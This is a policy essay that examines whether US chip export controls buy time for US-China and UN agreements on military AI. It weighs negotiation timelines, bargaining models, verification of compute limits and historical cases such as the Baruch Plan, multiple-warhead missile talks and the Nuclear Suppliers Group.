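On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting, so both can be held to its wording, but it is not a treaty and has no provision for checking compliance. It is also narrower than the text China had declined to sign in Seoul two months before, because it covers only the decision itself. The Seoul text also covered everything critical to informing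 that decision, which would include an AI system that warns of incoming missiles.

A year later the General Assembly voted on a resolution that demanded human control and oversight in the command of nuclear weapons. The United Nations recorded 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although the United States had affirmed something similar in Lima. The resolution also looked forward to the elimination of nuclear weapons, which may partly explain the US vote. That autumn the United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the First Committee approved by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

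The two governments returned to the subject under President Trump in September 2026. After a summit in Washington, they announced a channel for handling incidents that involve AI, a dialogue on AI planned for November, and a memorandum on military crisis communications that they had yet to sign, CBS News reported. Such a channel could keep an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't limit what either military may build.

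Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by superintelligence, the administration's word for AI. He added that it should not be allowed to act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff (2026) reports his remarks alongside an account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, gives the same account and mentions no agreement about military decisions.

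The American and Chinese accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a military rule. In the Chinese account, Xi makes a general appeal that would apply equally to civilian AI such as chatbots. In a third account, reported by the Guardian, the American delegation in Geneva said that week that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons, which is weaker than saying they had agreed on it.

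Both governments published the one sentence produced in Lima, but the only public account of the Shenzhen understanding so far is a television interview. Without a joint text, it is unclear what the understanding covers. "Involved" might mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on earlier that day. "Major military actions" might or might not include a drone attack on a single truck.

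### The timing objection

| Result | Start and end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Final text of the Political Declaration | First draft, February 2023, to November 2023 | 9 months |
| Lima sentence on nuclear weapons | Agreement to hold talks, November 2023, to November 2024 | 12 months |
| CCW elements | Mandate, November 2023, to September 2026 | 34 months |
| Binding CCW rule on autonomous weapons | First meeting, May 2014, to November 2026 | 150 months, and no rule yet |

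The controls delay China's best general models by two to eight months. Every result in the table took longer than that. The two quickest are a single sentence and a voluntary text that China rejected.

A delay moves the deadline back, which helps negotiators who would otherwise miss it by a little. People who doubt the argument for the controls usually object that the delay is useless because it lasts months and treaties take years. This doesn't follow as it stands, because negotiators need not wait for the delay before they start, and they started in 2014.

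The objection must be about how short the delay is. If China would field a weapon in January 2028 without the controls and in June 2028 with them, the controls make a difference only if states agree on a rule between those months. An agreement in December 2027 would have been in time without the controls, and one in September 2028 would be too late even with them.

If the talks are equally likely to succeed in any month of a five-year period that includes those five months, the chance that they succeed within the five months is 5/60, or about 8 per cent. A two-year delay would raise the chance to 40 per cent, but would require a far greater chip shortage than China has. Both figures assume that the talks will succeed at some point in the five years. If the chance of that is one in two, the figures fall to 4 and 20 per cent.

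The gap is wider still because a protocol enters into force only six months after 20 states have accepted it. The 2003 protocol entered into force three years after its adoption. On the same schedule, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would apply from late 2031, nine years after the first chip controls, and only to the states that had joined.

The Geneva talks are about autonomous weapons, which the chip controls barely delay. The controls mostly affect hacking with frontier models, but none of the texts from these four years sets a specific limit on such hacking. The incident channel comes closest, since an incident could well be a cyber attack.

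Diplomats may need less time than these long durations suggest. The experts met formally for only 30 days in three years, whereas the 25 days a year that the seven states proposed would have given them 75. The CCW's parties negotiated the 2003 protocol within about a year of deciding to. Outside the CCW, willing governments wrote the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions in about fifteen months, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a place where states could try something similar for autonomous weapons. However, a treaty that China did not join would not support the argument for restricting chips to buy time.

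Delegates in Geneva disagreed about whether more time would help. The American delegate told the September meeting that on some issues the group "simply needs more time". Austria's delegate had argued earlier in the meeting that another mandate only to discuss would not settle anything the last one had left open. After twelve years, Austria has the better case. Five more months will not produce a binding rule that governments do not want. If they do want one, the pace of the 2003 protocol suggests that they could have it in about a year, which is still more than twice the best estimate of the delay.

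### A narrower rule between two governments

Defenders of the controls can reply that a treaty among 128 states is the wrong comparison. The delay affects one country, so the rule needs only two governments to agree, and they can move quickly on a narrow subject. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Their agreement on preventing incidents between warships at sea took seven months, from the first talks in October 1971 to the signing in May 1972. Either timeline would fit within the upper estimate of the delay.

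This is a good reply, and the Lima agreement partly supports it. The sentence agreed there came a year after Biden and Xi had agreed to talk, and only six months after their officials first met. Beijing also agreed with Washington alone to a narrower version of what it had refused to sign among 60 states.

But the quick agreements have been about behaviour that neither side wanted anyway. There is no public sign that China or the United States had planned to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch, so neither gave anything up by agreeing to the Lima sentence, and neither needed to inspect the other. Both navies also had an interest in avoiding collisions between their warships. A ban on a useful weapon, however, requires each side to give up an advantage and find out whether the other has done the same.

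Each government might promise not to let AI agents hack into the networks that control the other's nuclear weapons. Both have reason to want such a promise, and they could draft it quickly. It would be hard to verify, because an intruder can hide where an attack came from, and a dormant intrusion may look the same whether a person or an AI model planted it. The promise would still have some value, as the Lima one does, and it is roughly the most that governments could negotiate before the delay ends.

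Fear also helped speed up the older agreements. The hotline agreement followed a crisis that had frightened both governments, and it had nothing to do with the delay in supplying some technology to Moscow. If a serious accident with military AI made both sides want a rule, they might agree on one in weeks, with or without chip controls.

### Did the chip controls produce any of these results?

The public record contains no example of a government changing its position after a chip control took effect, and no statement from a participant in the talks attributing a change to the controls. Without evidence of either kind, it is hard to credit the controls with a result.

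The Geneva talks began eight years before the chip controls, and the controls do not target the states that pushed hardest for a treaty, such as Austria, Brazil and Mexico. Russia faces a much stricter chip embargo than China and was the most stubborn opponent of a treaty. China had already called for a ban on use in 2018. It abstained in the first UN vote and now seems more open to a protocol. That change looks like the most likely effect of the controls, but it is at most a return to China's older position.

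China has mostly raised the chip controls as a grievance. On 17 October 2023 the United States announced the tighter thresholds for AI chips, and the next day Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposes "unilateral coercive measures" in the AI supply chain. The timing is weak evidence that the controls drove China towards governance, because officials must have prepared the initiative well before the US announcement, and the controls were among the things China proposed to govern. The Chinese delegation also raised the restrictions at the Geneva meeting in May 2024.

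The United States also did not trade relief from its chip controls for rules on military AI. Sixteen days after the Lima statement, it restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it published the rule on rented chips, to which two Chinese ministries objected. In the CNBC interview in which he described the understanding on military decisions, Bessent also said that the United States would restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. A bargain would probably have included some relief from the controls, and there is no sign that the United States offered any on either occasion.

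Xi affirmed the Lima sentence when the restrictions were two years old and getting tighter, and he agreed to the incident channel two years later. These dates are also evidence against the claim, made by the harshest critics of the controls, that no agreement on AI is possible while the restrictions last. Private exchanges may have linked the controls to the agreements, and outsiders could take decades to learn of it. On the evidence now available, the agreements of these four years would probably have been much the same if China had been able to buy every chip it wanted.

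## Whether a delay makes states more willing to agree

A delay helps negotiators only if governments want a rule, and chip controls affect whether they do. If the United States is well ahead of China, it may see little reason to accept limits, and China may refuse limits that would keep it behind. This matters for the fourth premise, that governments use the delay to reach an agreement, and the fifth, that the rules still hold after the delay ends.

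### The country that is ahead

A government that limits its own weapons in exchange for limits on a rival's gains less if the rival is weaker. President Trump reasoned this way on 26 September 2026, just after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, when he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, asked by a reporter whether the AI industry should slow down, he had answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026).

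Trump was talking about joint work on AI and a general slowdown, not about rules for weapons. Two months later in Shenzhen, according to the American account, he agreed that people should be involved in military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the agreement will not affect the competition with China and that American companies have to keep their lead. Trump's remark is therefore evidence that he would resist rules that narrow that lead, but not that he would resist every rule.

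A lead also removes one of the main reasons for restraint. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that states mostly kept the laws of war when their enemies did. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." States hold back largely because they fear that the enemy will retaliate in kind, and an army without the weapon can't do that. If the controls kept China from getting a weapon, American commanders would have less to fear from using it.

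A leading state that expects to be overtaken has an incentive to propose limits while it is still in a strong position. Anja Manuel made a similar case at Aspen in 2023. But if chip controls preserve the American lead, Washington will feel less urgency to follow her advice.

### The country that is behind

Whether a trailing country would agree to a rule depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the United States has ten large military data centres and China has two. A freeze at present numbers would make the American advantage permanent, so China would refuse it. A cap of five each would let China build three more and force the United States to close five, so China would gladly sign it but the United States would not.

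In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind. "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage," they write. They also expect China to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, tools and software without negotiating.

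If they are right about China's interests, the controls make the trailing side more eager for rules, which is part of what the argument for buying time requires. But that eagerness also makes the leading side suspicious. Their prediction of cheating rests on Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union and China's record on trade agreements, none of which involved AI.

China's behaviour fits Dodge and Hochberg's account only loosely. LBC's *China's AI warning to Trump* reports that Xi urged Trump in September to keep AI under human control, days after Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme of control". This is how Dodge and Hochberg would expect a follower and a leader to talk. Yet China declined to sign the Political Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul text of 2024. Neither would have slowed the United States much, so the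 refusals don't refute the account, but they do show that China isn't eager for just any rule.

### Promises that a stronger China would not keep

The political scientists James Fearon (*Rationalist Explanations for War*, 1995) and Robert Powell (*War as a Commitment Problem*, 2006) asked why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Part of their answer is that power shifts. A state that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to keep today's terms, because it will be able to demand better ones later. This commitment problem applies to arms treaties as well as to war.

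Suppose the United States and China compete for military influence worth 100 points a year, and each loses 10 points a year by competing in AI weapons. While the United States is ahead, it gets 70 points and China gets 30, or 60 and 20 after subtracting those losses. China expects to catch up in two years, after which each would get 50 points, or 40 after the same loss. A treaty would spare both sides the yearly loss, but the United States would lose 30 points once because inspectors would learn some of its secrets.

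| Over ten years | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 440 | 360 |
| 70–30 treaty that China keeps | 670 | 300 |
| 70–30 treaty that China leaves after two years | 430 | 380 |
| 60–40 treaty that both keep | 570 | 400 |

A 70–30 treaty reflects the balance at the start. If China kept it for ten years, it would end up with less than it would get without a treaty. China does best by signing and then leaving when it has caught up, because from the third year it would get 30 points a year by staying and 40 by leaving. It would have this incentive even if its promise to stay were sincere. The United States can foresee this, and a treaty that lasts two years leaves it slightly worse off than no treaty.

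With a 60–40 treaty, China has nothing to gain by leaving. The terms therefore have to reflect the balance both sides expect later, and chip controls make that balance harder to agree on. If Washington believes the controls will keep it ahead for all ten years, it expects 600 points without a treaty, or 60 a year, and needs 63 a year from a treaty to cover the cost of inspections as well. That leaves China with 37, which it would reject once it had caught up. Bessent told CNBC in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, so Washington may be close to believing it will stay ahead that long.

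A short delay barely changes the calculation. If the controls add five months to the two years, the smallest fixed share that China would prefer to no treaty falls from 36 points a year to 35. China would have to expect to trail for five of the ten years for a 70–30 treaty to be as good as no treaty, and even then it would do better by leaving after the fifth year.

The example includes no penalty for withdrawing. If China faced a penalty worth more than 10 points a year, through sanctions or the loss of something it valued, it would keep even the 70–30 treaty. Proposals to reward states with chips for complying are meant to create such a penalty.

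### Inspections that reveal too much

The 30 points that the United States loses to inspections in the example represent what Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, also political scientists, consider the main obstacle to arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they find that agreements fail when the inspection needed to catch a cheat would also expose too much about an honest state's forces. Lamberth and Scharre quote them as saying that transparency "might also reveal vulnerabilities that could be exploited". A less intrusive inspection would be safe to allow but would miss the cheating.

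Some weapons are easier to inspect safely than others. A satellite can count missile silos without revealing how to stop the missiles. Checking a rule on autonomous drones would require access to their software, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look the same as one that a pilot controls. But an inspector with a copy of a drone's object detector could work out a paint pattern that makes the drone overlook a tank.

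Even a thorough inspection might be out of date within minutes, because an army can install different software as soon as the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that would report every change to a weapon's software, but warn that an ordinary update on the eve of a war could then look like a breach of the treaty. They also mention code fixed permanently in a chip, and methods that might one day test a program without revealing how it works.

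Engineers need time to develop such methods, which is a reasonable argument for a delay. But they can do the work whether or not China is short of chips, and five extra months seem likely to remove few of the obstacles.

### Which uses of AI states might give up

Lamberth and Scharre expect arms control to succeed more often when a weapon has little military value, when people find it horrible, when the rule is clear and when each side can check that the other is complying. They add that a rule works better if states can avoid breaking it by accident and if only a few countries have to agree. They do not score particular uses of AI, but applying their four main conditions gives roughly the following.

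| Use of AI | Military value | Perceived horror | Clear rule | What rivals can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine decides on a nuclear launch | Low | Very high | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Drones that hunt people by themselves | High | High | Possible | Size and payload, not software |
| Hacking with a frontier model | High | Low | Difficult | Perhaps the training run |
| Planning and intelligence analysis | High | Low | Difficult | Almost nothing |

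Military value probably matters most to whether states want a limit. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier report by Lamberth and Scharre, calls it the most important influence. States have given up chemical weapons far more readily than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are more horrible, because chemical weapons are less useful. The launch decision is the only use in the table with low military value, and the only one on which Washington and Beijing have both published the same commitment.

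Chip controls slow hacking with frontier models more than any other military use of AI, but such hacking falls short on nearly every condition for an agreement. Governments value it, it does not horrify people as a drone that hunts them would, and programs that find software flaws to repair them work much like programs that find flaws to exploit. Autonomous drones are a better subject for a rule, but chip controls hardly delay them.

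Lamberth and Scharre find that a weapon can be easier to ban before armed forces come to rely on it for defence, which offers some support for buying time. The chip controls, however, delay only China's forces.

A delay could also postpone agreement, because governments that don't yet know what a weapon is good for tend to keep the option of using it, and people may not find it horrible until it has gone wrong. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects AI mistakes to cost lives repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, fielding the weapons later could also delay the error that leads to an agreement. That is hardly a reason to field them sooner, but governments may not get the full benefit of a five-month delay in their progress towards a rule.

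### Do the controls destroy trust?

Critics say the controls damage the trust any agreement needs, and Beijing's reaction to the November 2026 rule on rented chips gives them some support. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understandings. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council says in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that practically nothing upsets Beijing more than export controls, except perhaps Taiwan.

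Two days after the protests, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer cooperation on the risks of AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in person, which he had never done for another leader, and that the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says she thinks Beijing is showing restraint because it needs to stop a spiral of further controls and sees its relationship with Trump as the best way to do it.

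But Xi gave up nothing by calling for cooperation, and letting American inspectors into a military data centre would require far more trust. Chinese officials who think the controls are meant to hold their country back have reason to suspect that an American proposal for AI rules has the same purpose. The controls probably do the most damage to the prospects for agreements that need inspections.

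### Chips as payment for rules

The United States could offer to lift the export controls, which China resents, in return for China agreeing to rules. Beijing has shown interest in such a bargain. According to the Carnegie Endowment, when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Carnegie argues that Washington should reject any exchange of "chips for safety" in 2026, as it did in 2024.

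The United States has since bargained with its controls, but not for rules on AI. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing to American industry. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* cites the US trade representative as saying that the two sides did not discuss chip controls when Trump met Xi in May 2026. If Washington relaxes a control in return for minerals, it can't offer the same concession again for a limit on weapons.

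Chips may also be losing their value as an incentive. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s. Trump told Fox News the same week that he might allow sales of the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China has little reason to make a military concession for a chip it expects to get anyway. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators argue more controls will only speed up China's effort to make its own chips. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying weaker American chips, so the small number of H200 orders is poor evidence of what it would concede for the best ones.

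The commitment problem affects the American side too. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, and it could reverse a future promise just as quickly. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks this leaves Trump less room to keep his promises. China could accept limits on its weapons and then lose the chips under the next president.

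Using the controls to gain time also conflicts with offering to lift them in exchange for an agreement. The delay lasts only while China is short of chips, and lifting the controls ends the shortage. That is no problem if the rule holds by itself afterwards, but China might have signed only to get the chips. Given that risk, it would be better to supply the chips gradually and stop if China broke the rule.

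### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a permanent arrangement of this kind, the Secure Chips Agreement. Countries that make advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that regulate the training of the most powerful models and let an international agency verify this. If a state broke the rules, sales would stop until it complied again. Belfield models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards.

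Belfield would build the system in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep records of who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location.
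4. States that stay outside the international agency can no longer buy the chips in quantity.

The threat is credible because chips age quickly. A country that leaves the agreement keeps the chips it has, but it misses the next generation and gradually falls behind. In the treaty example, China would get 10 points a year less by staying in a 70–30 treaty than by leaving. If a steady supply of the best chips were worth more than that to China, it would have a reason to stay. But those chips would also help China catch up and make its own, so it would eventually lose that reason.

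Belfield expects critics to object that the agreement would encourage smuggling, would divide the world into countries that may have the chips and countries that may not, and could antagonise China. He answers that existing controls already encourage smuggling, that most assessments find the amount small, and that his plan at least gives China a way to regain access. Epoch AI's later estimates undermine his answer on smuggling. His point about regaining access is still reasonable, because the controls now in force restrict what China may buy without specifying what it could do to have the restrictions lifted.

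He also doubts that China would join the international agency soon, given its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the controls and American fears of espionage. He thinks a group of American allies is more likely. That might make frontier AI safer among the allies, but it would not bind China's military, which the chip controls are meant to slow. The nuclear comparison is also discouraging about timing because, by Belfield's account, the model agreement for nuclear inspections came thirteen years after the founding of the agency that carries them out.

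### What inspectors can learn from chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. It shows in detail how states could use chips to verify limits on AI, though it is not about weapons.

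The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. To enforce this, governments would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

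Such checks can work because a large training run requires tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to buy, house and power in secret. They can also work despite some smuggling, because 16 hidden H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible", in a section that they say an AI model largely wrote. They are right that nobody can tell from a chip count whether a finished model is being used to draft a legal brief or carry out a cyber attack. But they also want the United States to control chips that are already in circulation. To do that, it would have to find them, which is most of what the inspectors that Scher and colleagues propose would do.

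| Job | Compute needed | Under Scher and colleagues' compute limits |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | 10^26 operations | Banned |
| Train a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Train a 32-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's answers | 1.5 × 10^21 operations | No approval needed |
| Train the detector for a small attack drone | 2.7 × 10^18 operations | No approval needed |
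| Run one copy of DeepSeek-V3 | 16 H100s | Allowed outside monitored facilities |

The drone's detector takes about 1/3,700 of the compute at which monitoring would begin. Scher and colleagues can't lower that threshold enough to cover the detector, because inspectors would then have to monitor every gaming computer in the country.

Once the detector is in the drone, inspectors cannot learn anything about it by counting chips in data centres. Lamberth and Scharre suggest restricting things that outsiders can observe instead, for example by banning all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Inspectors could verify that ban far more easily, but armies would have to give up the remotely piloted drones they already use as well as the autonomous ones.

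The plan also faces political obstacles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead in AI, might expose sensitive information to inspectors and has too little political support to succeed today. A president who says that a leader doesn't "open it up" is unlikely to accept losing the lead or exposing sensitive information. Chinese leaders might like the equal limits, but they would have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres and let the coalition track the output of their chip factories. The more of its own chips China makes, the less it has to lose if the coalition cuts off its supply.

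## What earlier attempts to withhold weapons technology achieved

The United States and its allies have kept an advantage in weapons technology before, and have sometimes negotiated while it lasted. Four cases are close enough to compare with chips. In the first two, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, and in the other two, suppliers kept equipment from smaller states.

| Case | What one side had or withheld | How long it lasted | What governments agreed meanwhile | What became of the rules |
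|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | The bomb and its design | 49 months | Nothing | No treaty until 1963 |
| Missiles with several warheads | A tested missile | About 5 years | A freeze on launchers that left warheads unlimited | Later limits, the last of which expired in 2026 |
| Nuclear exports | Plants that make bomb material | Since the mid-1970s, with large gaps | Stricter terms of supply in 1992, under a treaty of 1968 | Still in force |
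| Missile exports | Long-range missiles and their parts | Since 1987 | A voluntary code in 2002 | Still in force, without a ban on owning missiles |

### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union in August 1949. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan to a new United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

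Five days after Bernard Baruch presented the American plan, which put inspections before disarmament, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would ban the bomb, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. This was a commitment problem, since neither government trusted the other to take the second step. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

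The talks on international nuclear control had in effect failed after six months, 32 months before the US monopoly ended. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, blames the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept them from regulating nuclear technology together. They did not set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, until 1957, and at first it had little authority.

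The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave negotiators an opportunity, because only one country had bombs to give up and inspectors would not have had to search for a hidden Soviet arsenal. But it also gave Stalin a reason to refuse the Baruch Plan, which would have stopped his country just short of the bomb. American officials thought they had plenty of time. As late as the summer of 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

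Secrecy explains only part of the 49 months between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union started its main effort late, with an economy wrecked by the war. The United States shut even Britain and Canada out of most of its nuclear work after the war, but Soviet spies had already got into the wartime bomb project, and Moscow also used captured German scientists and equipment. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American one. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, so the theft of the design probably shortened the American lead by two or three years.

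### Missiles with several warheads

In August 1968 the United States first tested missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. It began to deploy them in June 1970. Talks with the Soviet Union on limiting strategic weapons, known as SALT, opened in November 1969, so for the first few months of the talks neither side had the new missiles in service.

In April 1970 the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks proposed a ban on testing and deploying missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads, with inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that allowed tests and required no such inspections. The American proposal would have kept the Soviet Union from testing such a missile, which it had not yet done, while the Americans kept the results of their own tests. The Soviet proposal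 would have let Moscow catch up in knowledge, and it was hard to verify because satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. Neither side accepted the other's proposal.

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but set no limit on warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and began to deploy them around 1975. Soviet missiles were larger, so they could carry more warheads. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 in total. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 of its largest type, the SS-18, with up to ten warheads each, or as many as 3,080. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about the consequences of multiple-warhead missiles.

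American technology arguably still helped the negotiations. Thirty months after the talks began, the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences on the same day as the agreement on launchers. Moscow had reason to fear the American defence system, and Washington used it as a bargaining chip. But the United States was bargaining with a weapon it was unsure about, while keeping the one it valued. Many senators doubted that the defence system was worth building, and the Senate had approved it in 1969 by a single vote.

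Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, writes that a government could build up an advantage and then propose limits from a position of strength, but that it is hard to persuade voters to pay for an advantage that exists only to be negotiated away. She sees an easier approach in the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where the great powers agreed to limit battleships after their budgets had already slowed construction.

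Of the four cases, the American lead in warheads is the weakest evidence about the effects of withholding technology. Western countries did restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc, which may have slowed Soviet work on accurate guidance, but the United States was about five years ahead mainly because it had started earlier. The case does show how a leading state behaves when it is a few years ahead.

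The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles with several warheads in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified. Later treaties cut the number of warheads. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

### Nuclear exports and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

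In nuclear trade, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came before most export controls. Governments signed it in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and suppliers promised help with civilian nuclear power in return. India did not join, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, is one of two ways to make the material for a bomb, and enriching uranium is the other.

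In response, the United States and the Soviet Union brought the main exporters together in 1975 as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its members agreed to hold back from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and to require inspections of what they did sell.

Gheorghe argues that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) worked. She traced who sold nuclear plants to whom from 1939 to 2014, using documents from twenty archives. Before the NSG, buyers played suppliers off against one another. India, for instance, let Britain know about its talks with France and got a better reactor on easier terms. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and only two between 1975 and 1990. After that, North Korea built them and South Africa gave them up.

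These numbers are small enough that the slowdown could be due to chance. Seven new nuclear states in 30 years is a rate that would produce 3.7 in the next 16. If new nuclear states kept appearing at that rate, independently and at random, there would be a 28 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer in those 16 years. The evidence for a slowdown is stronger over the whole period from 1975 to 2014. The old rate would have produced about nine new nuclear states, with about a 2 per cent chance of three or fewer, and there were three. Something did change, but the NPT, the end of the Cold War and American security guarantees all fall in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate.

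South Korea's nuclear weapons programme shows how hard it is to separate these causes. When the United States began to reduce its forces in Asia after 1969, Seoul sought a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. American analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years. Washington got France to withdraw its offer in exchange for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to stop financing the ones it had already sold. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. Losing the French plant mattered, but South Korea also faced financial threats from an ally whose troops it relied on, and Washington has no such leverage over Beijing.

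Drawing on British archives, Stewart (2025) finds in *Finally a functional regime* that the NSG did not meet between 1978 and 1991. France would not agree to limit supply to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and the other members stopped meeting instead of working on problems they could have solved. One such problem was trade in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying such goods, which nobody controlled, but the suppliers then took several years to coordinate restrictions on some of them, and Pakistan went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

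Iraq bought dual-use goods for a secret programme throughout the 1980s. According to King's College London's *India, Pakistan and the NSG*, the discovery of that programme led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to resume meeting, and by April 1992 it had agreed on a list of dual-use goods and on full inspections as a condition of supply. This evidence doesn't refute Gheorghe, because the restraint on selling whole plants continued while the group was not meeting. But it means that for fifteen years the controls did not cover the parts a patient buyer could use to build its own plant.

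### Kemp's evidence on centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines how some twenty countries developed the machine. It concludes that nearly any state can build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. A small plant is also very hard to detect.

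Accounts of the study give different counts of its cases. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. On either count, well over half of these states could manage without much help.

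Long before, an American nuclear contractor had warned US officials that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly. The National Security Archive published the contractor's report after it was declassified.

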